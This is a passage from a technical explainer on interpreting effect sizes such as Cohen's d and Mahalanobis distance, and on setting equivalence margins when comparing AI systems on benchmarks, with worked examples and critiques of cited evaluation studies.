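Some of the disagreement is about what a large D means. Replication Index's *Making Mountains Out of Molehills* (2025) accepts that combining many small differences helps to predict which group someone belongs to, but denies that it reveals one large difference with a single cause. It argues that almost any two groups could be separated with enough predictors. Ward (2023), in *When small effect sizes become huge*, defends the measure after reanalysing data on people with synaesthesia, who may, for example,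 see letters in colour. He argues that many small-to-medium differences can amount to a very large one, and that psychologists have therefore underestimated how much people differ.

These positions are compatible if D measures only how well a set of scores separates two groups. Gelman supports the analysis as a description but finds a D of 2.71 hard to interpret, and suggests calculating D for other pairs of groups, such as young and old people, for comparison. An evaluator could similarly report D for two versions of the same model next to D for two rival models. Eagly and Revelle recommend reading D together with the separate values of d, which is sensible for benchmarks too.

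### Use in comparisons of AI systems

Recent preprints don't seem to report the one-score form of Mahalanobis distance for two AI systems. This is not surprising, since d gives the same magnitude and also shows which system is ahead. Even d is uncommon. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) describes effect sizes as largely unexplored in language processing and machine learning more broadly.

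The closest examples use several dimensions. *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) represents machine translations of a sentence as points in a space and calculates the Mahalanobis distance between each pair, and between each machine translation and a human one. These distances are between individual outputs, so they are not comparable with a d between two systems' means.

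*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares the style of language models' writing with that of human texts on several dimensions. It divides the average gap on each dimension by a standard error, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root to get one number per model. This resembles D but ignores any correlations between the dimensions. It also uses standard errors instead of standard deviations, so the number depends on how many texts the benchmark includes.

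## What small, medium and large mean for Cohen's d and Mahalanobis distance

Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On his scale, A's lead of 0.25 over B is slightly above small. Some AI evaluation tools use the same values. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for evaluating language models on large datasets, lists all three. A widely used textbook labels the square of Mahalanobis distance differently, and a gap that is medium on Cohen's scale can be small on the textbook's.

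### How Cohen chose his values

Cohen offered these values as starting guesses for researchers planning a study. In *A Power Primer*, he says he intended a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye. He set a small effect noticeably below that but not so low as to be trivial, and a large effect as far above medium as small was below it. He illustrated a medium effect with the difference in average height between 14- and 18-year-old girls, about half an SD, and a small effect with the difference between 15- and 16-year-old girls, about 0.2 SDs.

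A rough guess at the effect size is often enough for planning a study. Cohen calculates that a study needs 393 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, 64 for a medium one and 26 for a large one. By the same calculation, detecting a gap like the one between A and B would take about 250 questions per system if the two systems answered separate sets.

Cohen acknowledged that he set the values subjectively. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) note in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* that he never systematically reviewed published effects to see which sizes were typical. Cohen recommended the labels only when researchers had no better basis for estimating an effect. Del Giudice calls this one of the least successful warnings in the history of statistics, because researchers have often used the labels to judge the importance of results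 they already had.

The labels' meanings also vary between papers. Cohen gave three points on a scale, but *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), a study of why language models give wrong answers, calls everything below 0.2 small and adds "very large" for values above 1.5. Dwivedi and Soni start "very large" at 1.2. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) calls differences below 0.4 negligible, although 0.4 is closer to Cohen's medium than to his small. A write-up that uses one of these labels should therefore also give the number.

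### The labels for D squared

Pituch and Stevens (2016), in *Applied Multivariate Statistics for the Social Sciences*, call a D squared of 0.25 small, 0.50 medium and anything above 1 large. The same chapter gives Cohen's labels for d. When there is only one score, D squared equals d squared. The table converts each set of labels to the other scale.

| Label | Cohen's d | The same gap as D squared | Pituch and Stevens's D squared | The same gap as d, with one score |
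|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.64 | Above 1 | Above 1 |

Cohen calls a d of 0.5 medium, but Pituch and Stevens call the corresponding D squared, 0.25, small. Cohen calls a d of 0.8 large, but its square, 0.64, is only a little above the value they call medium. The D squared for A and B is 0.06, about a quarter of the value Pituch and Stevens call small.

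The book isn't entirely consistent in its labels. It reprints a table that Stevens published in 1980, showing the chance of detecting a difference when D squared is 0.25, 0.64, 1 or 2.25. These are the squares of 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1.5, and the first two of those are Cohen's medium and large values of d. Yet the book calls a D squared of 0.64 moderate in the accompanying text and 0.67 medium in a worked example. In another example it calls 0.96 large, although that is just below its stated threshold for large.

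Pituch and Stevens intended their labels for several variables at once, where separate gaps add up. If two uncorrelated scores each have a d of 0.5, D squared is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so two medium gaps on Cohen's scale make a medium D squared. The two scales match less well when the scores are correlated. In one of the book's examples, two groups differ by 0.5 SDs on two variables and by 0.2 SDs on a third. D squared would be 0.54 if the variables were uncorrelated, but their correlations are between 0.3 and 0.5, which reduces it to 0.33.

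The number of variables also affects how easy a given D squared is to detect. With 50 people in each group and a D squared of 0.25, the chance of a significant result is 70% with one variable, 60% with two and 40% with seven. The labels don't account for this, and Real Statistics' *Hotelling's T-square Effect Size*, a guide for users of a statistics package, repeats them without mentioning the number of variables. It also applies them to a single-sample test, which an analyst would use for paired differences. For paired differences on one score, D squared is the square of d_z, not of the pooled d.

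For a single score, any label should come from Cohen's scale, not from the labels for D squared. For several scores, reporting D, the number of scores and each score's d is better than choosing a label.

### A threshold for checking that groups are alike

Medical researchers also use d to check whether two groups of patients are similar enough to compare. Outside a randomised trial, patients who took a drug may differ in age or health from patients who didn't, so researchers reweight the patients to make the groups similar. They then calculate d for each characteristic, and usually take a value above 0.1 as a sign that the groups still differ too much.

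*Evaluation and comparison of covariate balance metrics in studies with time-dependent confounding* (Adenyo, Guertin and colleagues, 2024) extends this check to several characteristics at once. It proposes a maximum D squared of 0.01 times the number of characteristics. For one characteristic, the limit is 0.01, the square of the usual 0.1 threshold. For ten, it is 0.10, which D squared reaches when the characteristics are uncorrelated and each differs by 0.1. Unlike Pituch and Stevens's labels, this limit rises with the number of characteristics.

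An evaluator could use the same check on two random subsets of a benchmark, to see whether the questions are similar in length or topic. The check isn't suitable for deciding whether two systems are equally good. If one system gets about 70% of its answers right, a d of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of 4 to 5 percentage points, which many developers would consider a real improvement.

### What a d looks like in the scores

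Three percentages describe the same gap more concretely than a label. Del Giudice gives their formulas:

overlap of the two distributions = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

share of A's marks above B's median = Φ(d)

chance that a random mark from A beats a random mark from B = Φ(d/√2)

Here d is positive because A has the higher mean. Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution, or bell curve, that lies below a point x SDs above its mean. Most spreadsheets can calculate it.

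The overlap formula uses half of d because two equally wide bell curves cross midway between their means. The formula for the random marks uses √2 because the difference between two independent marks has twice the variance of one mark.

| d | Overlap | Share of A's marks above B's median | Chance that a random mark from A beats one from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 54% | 53% |
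| 0.2 | 92% | 58% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 69% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 32% | 98% | 92% |

Even at a "large" d of 0.8, the two distributions mostly overlap. Someone who saw a single mark and had to guess which of two such systems received it would be right about 66% of the time. For A and B, the figure is 55%.

Some authors instead report overlap as a percentage of the total area that the two curves cover. For a d of 0.5, this gives 67% instead of 80%. The 10% overlap reported for men's and women's personalities was calculated this way. As a share of each sex's own distribution, it would have been about 18%.

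With several scores, the same formulas work with D in place of d, but the results mean something different. In the earlier example where A's programs work better than B's but are harder to read, D is 0.50. The 64% in the table is the chance that a random program from A is more typical of A than a random program from B is.

### Why right-or-wrong marks break the formulas

The formulas assume that both systems' marks follow bell curves with the same variance. The marks of A and B don't quite fit this assumption. A's marks have a mean of 0.70 and an SD of 0.30, so a bell curve would put 16% of them above the maximum of 1. The figures of 90%, 60% and 57% are therefore approximate.

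The problem is worse when every answer is either right or wrong. Systems H and J get 74% and 66% of their answers right, which gives a d of 0.18. The table compares the formulas' results with the actual figures.

| | Formula | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 93% | 92% |
| Share of H's marks above J's median | 57% | 0% |
| Chance that a random mark from H beats one from J | 55% | 25% |

J gets more than half its answers right, so its median mark is 1, which is the highest possible mark. A random mark from H is higher than a random mark from J only when H is right and J is wrong, which happens 0.74 × 0.34 = 25% of the time. J's mark is higher 17% of the time, and the other 58% of comparisons are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives H 54%, close to the formula's 55%. But a reader told that H "beats J 55% of the time" would probably not guess that most of the comparisons are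 ties.

These figures compare answers to questions drawn separately for each system. When H and J answer the same questions, counting the questions that only one of them gets right is simpler. For partial-credit marks, an analyst can compare every mark from A with every mark from B and count the wins and ties, without assuming a distribution.

Marking answers right or wrong also limits which of Cohen's labels a gap can reach. Between two systems near 50%, a small effect is a gap of about 10 points, a medium one about 24 and a large one about 37. Against a system that already scores 90%, even a perfect system would have a d of only 0.47, so no improvement on that system could count as medium.

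Pituch and Stevens describe a hypothetical medical treatment that raises the survival rate from 34% to 66%. They use it to show that a result can account for only 10% of the variance and still be far from trivial. The d is 0.68, which is below Cohen's threshold for "large" even though the treatment nearly doubles the number of survivors.

### Typical effects in psychology

Cohen preferred to judge an effect against earlier results in the same field. Schäfer and Schwarz tested whether this works in psychology. They drew 900 effects at random from articles without pre-registration, across nine branches of the subject, and also collected effects from 93 pre-registered studies. Researchers pre-register a study by publicly recording their planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the impressive results.

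They converted most of the effects to correlations, divided each set into thirds by size, and took the middle value of each third as a typical small, medium or large effect. The table converts these correlations to approximate values of d, assuming two groups of equal size.

| | Cohen | Not pre-registered | Pre-registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
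| Large | 0.8 | 1.58 | 0.90 |

A d of 0.5 would be well below the middle of the published effects without pre-registration, but well above the middle of the pre-registered ones. Schäfer and Schwarz attribute the difference between the two groups mainly to selective analysis and publication. Some of it may come from the choice of studies, since more than half of the pre-registered ones were replications of earlier work. But they also cite a project that repeated 28 studies and found that the median d fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

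Effects were also larger in some branches of psychology than in others. They were largest in experimental and biological psychology, where instruments tend to be more reliable, and much smaller in social and developmental psychology. Effects were larger in studies that measured the same people more than once than in studies that compared separate groups. Schäfer and Schwarz conclude that general labels are not useful, and that comparisons with published effects are unreliable until more pre-registered studies exist. Until then, they suggest looking at the effect in its original units.

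### Is there a scale for AI benchmarks?

No one seems to have done a similar survey of AI benchmarks. Search engine researchers have long had a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, who considered a score difference of more than 0.05 noticeable and one of more than 0.10 material. These thresholds are in raw units and don't take the SD into account, so they can't be converted to a general scale for d.

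*Response drift across frontier large language models* reports d for each of the 45 pairs among ten models, which it divides into two tiers. The values exceed 1.4 for pairs from different tiers and are below 0.4 for pairs within the tier of eight models. These values may not apply to other tests, because the questions accounted for unusually little of the variation. In one domain, differences between models accounted for 81% of the variance in scores and differences between questions for only 5%. On a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong, a d of 1.4 would require a gap of about 50 points.

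The gaps that attract attention on leaderboards are usually far smaller. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of two models scoring 78.3% and 77.5%, a difference that can lead to headlines and product decisions. The d for this gap is about 0.02, a tenth of what Cohen called small. The paper also reports an actual gap of 0.46 points between two models on HellaSwag, a 10,042-question test of everyday reasoning. Here d is about 0.01, and whether the gap is significant depends on which statistical test is used. Cohen's labels can't distinguish between gaps like these because the gaps are all far below his value for small.

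A scale based on published AI results could have the same bias as the one in psychology. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that many experiments in language processing were too small to detect realistic improvements reliably. When such an experiment finds a significant improvement, it is likely to exaggerate the true effect or even get its direction wrong. Typical values of d taken from published improvements would therefore probably be too high.

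Researchers can instead compare an effect with other variation in the same study. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far five models' positions on two ideological scales shifted between English and Spanish. It divided each shift by the SD of the models' English positions, and separately by the SD of the shifts across repeated runs. One of the models, Mistral Large, shifted by 3.43 between-model SDs on the first scale and 1.35 on the second. In run-to-run SDs, the shifts were 2.73 and 3.66, so the second scale now had the larger shift. All four figures are large by Cohen's benchmarks. The two comparisons are more informative because they show that changing the language moved this model further than the typical spread among models, and well beyond its random variation. However, the SD among models is a rough estimate because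 it comes from only five of them.

An evaluator could do something similar with a single benchmark by calculating d for every pair of neighbouring systems on its leaderboard. If A's lead over B were larger than 45 of 50 such gaps, a reader would learn more from that than from the word "small". The comparison should include every system tested, because a list of announced improvements would leave out the attempts that failed.

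## Deciding whether a gap is large enough to matter

A company that uses system B is thinking of replacing it with system A. It knows that A's 8-point lead is very unlikely to be luck and that a d of 0.25 is slightly above what Cohen called small, but neither fact settles whether to switch. For that it needs a margin, the smallest raw gap that would change its decision. The procedure has four steps:

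1. Name the decision, such as replacing B with A.
2. Choose the margin in the benchmark's own units and write it down before anyone sees the results.
3. Estimate the gap and its confidence interval, using the paired SE if both systems answered the same questions.
4. Compare the whole interval with the margin.

The paired 95% interval for A's lead runs from 5.2 to 10.8 points. Three companies with different margins would read it differently.

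| Margin | Where the interval lies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Entirely above the margin | A's lead is large enough to matter |
| 10 points | On both sides of the margin | Undecided |
| 12 points | Entirely between −12 and 12 | A's lead is too small to matter |

The second company can't stay with B just because the measured lead of 8 points is below its threshold of 10, since the true lead could be 10.8. It can test more questions or choose on other grounds. For the third company, A is still the better system, even though statisticians would call A and B "equivalent within 12 points". That phrase means only that the gap is smaller than 12 points.

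A result that isn't statistically significant needs the same comparison. If A and B had answered only 25 questions, the interval would run from about −4 to 20 points. Because that includes zero, a paper might report "no significant difference", although A could be 20 points ahead. Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, calls this a "vacuous null", as opposed to a "bounded null", where the interval excludes every gap that would matter. He wrote about finance, but the distinction applies to benchmarks too. He also describes split verdicts, and this result would be one if the margin were 5 points, because the interval rules out a meaningful lead for B but not for A.

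Choosing the margin before seeing the results matters because a small change in it can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap and looks for evidence against that assumption. An equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin, so the data have to show that it is smaller. The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of 12 points, it checks two possibilities:

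1. A leads by 12 points or more. The observed lead is 4 points below that, or 2.8 SEs. Chance would produce a result this low only 0.3% of the time.
2. B leads by 12 points or more. The observed result is 20 points away from that, or 13.9 SEs, so this possibility is out of the question.

Both probabilities are below 5%, so A and B pass. With a margin of 10 points, the first probability is 8% and they fail.

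Both tests pass exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end. For A and B, it runs from 5.6 to 10.4 points, so 10.4 is the smallest margin they could pass. Some researchers report this smallest margin when they haven't set one in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does so for several null results, and describes the figures as exclusion bounds instead of declarations of equivalence. These bounds rule out larger effects but can't show that smaller ones are negligible.

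The range from −12 to 12 is also called the region of practical equivalence, which Shim (2025), in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance*, defines as the range of effects that people treat as practically the same. A Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to the possible sizes of the gap, so it can give the probability that the gap lies in this region. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, uses this method to interpret its null results. If every gap between A and B was equally plausible beforehand, the lead has a 92% probability of being below 10 points and a 99.7% probability of being below 12. The second company might reasonably act on the 92% probability if a wrong choice would be easy to reverse.

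Equivalence is expensive to establish. A standard formula gives the number of questions:

questions needed = (2.93 × SD of the paired differences / margin)².

This gives an 80% chance of passing TOST if the true gap is zero. If the true gap is larger, the test needs more questions. For two systems whose paired differences vary as much as those of A and B, it would need about 790 questions for a margin of 3 points and about 7,100 for a margin of 1 point. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses 2.49 instead of 2.93 and gives the chance of passing as 80%, but the correct figure is about 60% because the result has to pass both tests.

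For right-or-wrong marks, the SD is roughly the square root of the share of questions on which the systems disagree. Comparing two systems that disagree on 14% of questions therefore takes about 3,000 questions for a margin of 2 points. Harder benchmarks don't necessarily need more questions. In Singh's data, GPQA, a difficult science test, typically needed fewer than MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because models disagreed less often on GPQA.

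Singh studies compressed models, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory. Developers often say that compression leaves performance practically unchanged. Singh audited 16 such claims from papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a margin in advance, and five reported too little for a reader to assess the claim numerically. The audit doesn't show that any of the claims is false.

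### Where a margin can come from

The most direct source is money. Suppose A costs 3 cents more per answer than B, and staff must repair every imperfect answer. Repairing an answer that earned no marks costs $1, and repairing a half-right one costs 50 cents. Each point of A's lead then saves an average of 1 cent per answer, so A has to lead by 3 points to pay for itself:

margin = extra price per answer / cost of repairing an answer with no marks.

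The margin is 10 points if the full repair costs only 30 cents, and 12 points if it costs 25 cents. So the three companies in the first table could be paying the same prices for the same systems and differ only in how much a mistake costs them.

Krishnamachari gives the example of a method that improves the main metric by 3% but multiplies the overhead by ten, and says it is not a clear winner. A calculation like the one above could show whether such a method is better overall. A company should also include the one-off cost of switching, divided by the number of answers it expects to need.

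An average score is a poor guide when a few mistakes are much worse than the rest. If one medical assistant gives dangerous advice on 2 questions in 1,000 and another on 1 in 1,000, the gap is a tenth of a percentage point, but the first gives dangerous advice twice as often. Dangerous answers therefore need a separate margin. Showing that two systems are within a tenth of a percentage point of each other would take about 25,700 questions by the formula for equivalence tests, if the systems disagreed on 0.3% of them. A separate test of risky cases would usually be more practical.

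Human judgements can supply a margin when the scores measure quality. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because annotators typically disagree by more than that. Their disagreement gives only limited support for the margin, because two people may differ by 10 points on one translation, but such differences largely cancel in an average over hundreds of translations, and readers might notice a consistent 3-point gap. A more convincing margin would be the gap at which people who are shown the output of pairs of systems start to prefer one.

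Past results are another common source of margins, though the margin they justify depends on the decision. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, allows a difference of 10 points between the two languages because its difficulty levels have the same tolerance. Twelve models passed the equivalence test, although four of them had statistically significant gaps of up to 4.8 points. The margin is reasonable for checking that a puzzle has the same difficulty level in both languages, but it would be far too wide for choosing between two models.

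*Response drift across frontier large language models* treats differences of less than 5 points among eight of its ten models as negligible, because the gap between those eight and the other two is 30 to 48 points. This explains why 5 points is small relative to that gap, but not why it would be too small to matter to someone choosing among the eight. The study also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points, which helps readers who disagree with the 5-point margin.

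### Raw or standardised margins

Tan argues for raw units because people make decisions in them. A buyer can work out what 3 percentage points are worth, but would have to convert 0.1 standard deviations back to raw units first. He would use a standardised margin only when the outcome has no natural units, as with an index.

A standardised margin also changes with the spread of the marks. For A and B, 0.2 SDs is 6.4 points. For two systems that score around 70% on right-or-wrong questions, the same margin is about 9 points, even if a wrong answer does the user the same harm. If the denominator is the run-to-run SD of 0.01, the margin is only 0.2 points, so almost any gap would seem to matter. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports values of d above 30 for comparisons based on three runs, and warns that they are not conventional effect sizes. Its equivalence tests sensibly use a raw margin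 of 5 percentage points.

The case for standardised margins is strongest for ratings and questionnaires, where the raw points mean little to most readers and researchers may want one rule for several scales. Researchers still need to justify the rule they choose.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) shows how the choice of margin can change the result. Listeners rated audio from two systems on a five-point scale, and the ratings had an SD of 0.88. A common rule of thumb sets the margin at half an SD, or 0.44 points. The researchers chose a stricter margin of 0.25 points, and the systems passed the equivalence test because the 90% interval for the difference in mean rating ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The systems would have failed with a margin of 0.18 points, which corresponds to Cohen's small effect of 0.2 SDs.

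For most benchmarks, it is better to set the margin in raw units and give its size in SDs as extra information. If the margin is set in SDs instead, evaluators often can't know in advance how many points it represents, because they have to estimate the SD from the same results they are testing.

### What an evaluation could have detected

An evaluation with too few questions may fail to detect a gap large enough to matter. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the true gap that would have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. It is about 2.8 SEs, or 4.0 points for A and B. If A's true lead had been 3 points, the measured gap would often not have reached significance with 400 questions. About 725 questions would lower the MDE to 3 points.

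Shim uses "MDE" for the smallest effect a researcher cares about. This report calls that effect the margin, which depends on the decision, and reserves "MDE" for a quantity that depends on the data.

In an audit of systems that answer questions about long videos, Lin found minimum detectable effects (MDEs) of 8.3 to 10.4 points for comparisons with 200 questions. Published improvements from selecting better video frames are typically between 1 and 5 points, so a 200-question test would usually miss gains of that size.

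Lin then compared four frame-selection methods against even spacing on all 900 questions. All four passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, but none passed with a 3-point margin. The best method gained 1.9 points, with a 90% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Lin took the 5-point margin from the top of the range of published gains and describes it as a choice, not a measure of noise. The results rule out a gain of 5 points on this benchmark with this model, but not one of 3 or 4, which could still be worth having. Testing the best method with a 3-point margin would take about 2,300 questions, by the formula for equivalence tests.

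The MDE is most useful before an evaluation. Afterwards, the interval shows which gaps remain possible. An observed gap can be statistically significant even if it is smaller than the MDE, as with a gap of 2.2 SEs.

### Margins in two studies with AI judges

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) studied whether a language model can stop imitating books after training on them. They trained a small Llama model on about 500 excerpts from Dutch literature published before 1900, translated into English and modern Dutch, then used unlearning to make it forget roughly 130 of the excerpts. Another language model compared the Llama model's output with the originals on features such as writing style and plot, and scored the similarity as 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

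Researchers in one study used two one-sided tests (TOST) with a margin of 0.1 to test whether unlearning had returned the model to its original state. They considered 0.1 the smallest meaningful difference because it is roughly half a category. It is half of the narrower steps on their scale and a third of the wider ones. They say they chose the spacing of the scores by judgement, so the margin depends on that judgement too.

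None of the unlearned models passed the equivalence test on any measure of copying, style or content. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that the models remained noticeably more similar to the books than the original model was. Failing the test doesn't prove this, because a model can also fail when the data are too imprecise. And the table they cite compares the unlearned models with the trained ones, not the original model. In one row, the difference of 0.08 is inside the margin but the p-value is 0.30, so the result is undecided.

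The average scores are better evidence. On excerpts that the model was supposed to remember, style similarity was 0.23 to 0.30 before training and about 0.85 after unlearning, a difference far larger than the 0.1 margin. On excerpts it was supposed to forget, the English model's score rose from 0.18 before training to between 0.25 and 0.35 after unlearning. That difference is close to the margin, so a reader would need its confidence interval to judge it.

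Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when the same request is worded differently. They gave 880 items to 25 judges and subtracted the disagreement that occurred when a judge saw identical instructions twice. They treated a loss of agreement below 0.02, or 2 verdicts in 100, as too small to matter. They report setting this threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

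| Task | Average loss of agreement | SE | Above the 0.02 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how well a summary holds together | 0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Checking a fact | 0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Choosing the preferred answer | 0.045 | 0.012 | Not established |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 0.034 | 0.010 | Not established |

The standard errors account for several judges coming from the same company and possibly sharing weaknesses. If the researchers had treated all 25 judges as independent, all four tasks would have passed.

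The late choice of threshold matters more for some of these results than for others. If the test is repeated with the published averages and standard errors, all four tasks pass a threshold of 0.01, but only the summary ratings pass one of 0.04. The finding about summaries therefore holds under any plausible threshold, while the finding that two of the four tasks show a meaningful loss depends on the threshold the researchers chose.

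Results for individual judges were much less certain. Bellibatlu and colleagues considered 87 combinations of judge and task reliable enough to interpret, but in 36 of them the estimated loss was smaller than its minimum detectable effect (MDE). They call these 36 results uninformative and don't count them as evidence that rewording has no effect.

### A fixed benchmark or a wider population of questions

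The interval of 5.2 to 10.8 points assumes that the 400 questions are a sample from a larger pool. Someone who cares only about those 400 questions needs a different interval. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, formalises this distinction by defining two measures. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included.

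The estimated gap is usually about the same for a fixed benchmark and for the wider population of questions, but the standard errors differ. On a fixed benchmark, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the systems' answers, and repeated runs can remove nearly all of it. For the wider population, the choice of questions adds uncertainty that repeated runs can't reduce.

Systems C and D from the earlier example are 8 points apart on 400 questions, and their long-run marks correlate at 0.8. The variance of their paired differences is 0.04 between questions, and randomness in the answers adds 0.22 for a single run.

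| Runs per question | 95% interval for these 400 questions | 95% interval for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 to 12.6 points | 3.0 to 13.0 points |
| 10 | 6.5 to 9.5 points | 5.6 to 10.4 points |
| No limit | Exactly 8 points | 6.0 to 10.0 points |

With ten runs and a margin of 6 points, C's lead is large enough on the benchmark but may or may not be large enough for the wider population. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, describes the same result with real models. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks, and some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

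The usual SE formula gives an interval that is valid for the wider population but too wide for the fixed benchmark. Keller and colleagues also propose a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. The model can narrow the interval for the wider population, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the fixed-benchmark interval for comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider interval when the problems represent a population of tasks. The same comparison often fits both descriptions. A leaderboard that reports which system did better on the benchmark questions can use the narrower, fixed-benchmark interval. A company choosing between A and B needs the wider one because it will ask different questions.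 Even the wider interval covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

### Small average gains can hide many changes

Two systems whose average scores differ too little to matter may still differ on many individual questions. Singh describes two compressed versions of the same model that scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems. Switching from one to the other changed 9.1% of the answers from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. In a larger collection of published results, Singh found 145 cases in which a compressed model had exactly the same score as the original. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right.

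Some of these changes could be luck. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate luck from lasting change with a method from clinical psychology for judging whether a patient has really improved. He gave an older and a newer version of each of two small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. For every question, he divided the change in the share of right answers by an estimate of its SE, and counted the change as reliable if the result was above 1.96.

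The newer Qwen model scored 2.8 points higher than the older version, a d of only about 0.06. It did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. The other 1,440 showed no reliable change, mostly because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. A newer Llama model gained 1.6 points and showed a similar pattern, but the paper gives inconsistent counts for it.

Cacioli's method uses one average SE for all questions, which is too small for questions that a model gets right about half the time. On such a question, luck could easily change the result by two answers in ten, which was enough to count as a reliable change. He reports that using separate estimates for different levels of difficulty made even more changes count as reliable. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for most of the Qwen changes, because the median change was nine answers in ten.

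He also compared the counts with what random "older" and "newer" labels would produce. The 306 improvements slightly exceeded the upper limit of 299, while the 254 declines did not. That limit is what 560 coin tosses would give, so the comparison seems to test only whether improvements outnumbered declines. It doesn't show that the declines were noise.

The newer Qwen model improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, and the newer Llama model got worse in physics. A law firm that switched to the newer Qwen model because of its higher average might have got worse answers. The firm should set its margin for the gap on legal questions and make sure the benchmark has enough of them.

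These results come from two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the proportions may differ for larger systems. Changes are easy to count on any benchmark, but counts from single runs are unreliable. When Cacioli compared one answer per question from each Llama version, 83 of the 329 apparent changes were not reliable over ten runs.

### What to report

Krishnamachari's minimum standard for an evaluation includes effect sizes with 95% intervals, paired comparisons where possible, and a clear unit of analysis. Singh would add a margin, the number of questions it requires, and the number of answers that changed in each direction. Tan suggests stating the margin and its source in two or three sentences before the results, next to the basic description of the data.

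For A and B, a complete report could fit in a short table.

| Item | Entry for A and B |
|---|---|
| Decision and margin | Replace B if A leads by more than 3 points, because A costs 3 cents more per answer and a full repair costs $1 |
| When the margin was set | Before testing |
| Scores | A 70%, B 62%, a gap of 8 points |
| 95% interval | 5.2 to 10.8 points, paired, for the wider population of similar questions |
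| Conclusion | A's lead exceeds the margin |
| Data | 400 unrelated questions, one run per system |
| Spread | SDs of 30 and 34 points across questions, correlation 0.6 |
| Standardised difference | d = 0.25, using the pooled SD across questions |

The report should also give the number of questions on which each system did better. If users will rely on some subjects more than others, it should break the gap down by subject. If the evaluators can publish the marks for every question, a company with different repair costs can apply its own margin, and a company with different needs can recalculate the gap for the questions it cares about.

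## Comparing standardised gaps across benchmarks

Dividing by the SD removes the units from a gap, but that isn't enough to make two benchmarks comparable. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* claims in general that effect sizes put studies with different setups and datasets on the same scale, and so make them comparable. But if A leads B by a d of 0.25 on a programming benchmark and 0.50 on a mathematics one, it doesn't follow that A's advantage is twice as large in mathematics.

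### What stays the same when the scale changes

Adding a constant to every mark on a benchmark, or multiplying every mark by the same positive number, changes neither d nor Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the makers of the 400-question benchmark convert its marks from a 0-to-1 scale to a 200-to-800 scale by multiplying by 600 and adding 200. A's mean becomes 620 and B's becomes 572. The added 200 cancels in the subtraction, so the gap is 48. The SD is 600 times larger, at 192, so d is still 48 / 192 = 0.25.

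The usual correction for guessing is a conversion of this kind. Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, notes that random answers to four-option questions earn 25%. To correct for this, an analyst subtracts 0.25 from each mark and divides by 0.75. An 8-point gap grows to 10.7 points, but d stays the same.

Guessing reduces d, and correcting the scores for guessing doesn't restore it. Suppose one system knows the answers to 50% of the questions and another knows 40%. If they have to write out their answers, d is 0.20. If they choose from four options and guess when they don't know, they score 62.5% and 55%, and d is 0.15. The correction restores the 10-point gap, but d stays at 0.15 because the SD still includes the variation from guessing.

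### Right-or-wrong marks

When every mark is 0 or 1, the mean determines the SD. The same 8-point gap therefore gives a different d at different scores:

- From 50% to 58%, the SD is 0.50 and d is 0.16.
- From 90% to 98%, the SD is 0.23 and d is 0.34.

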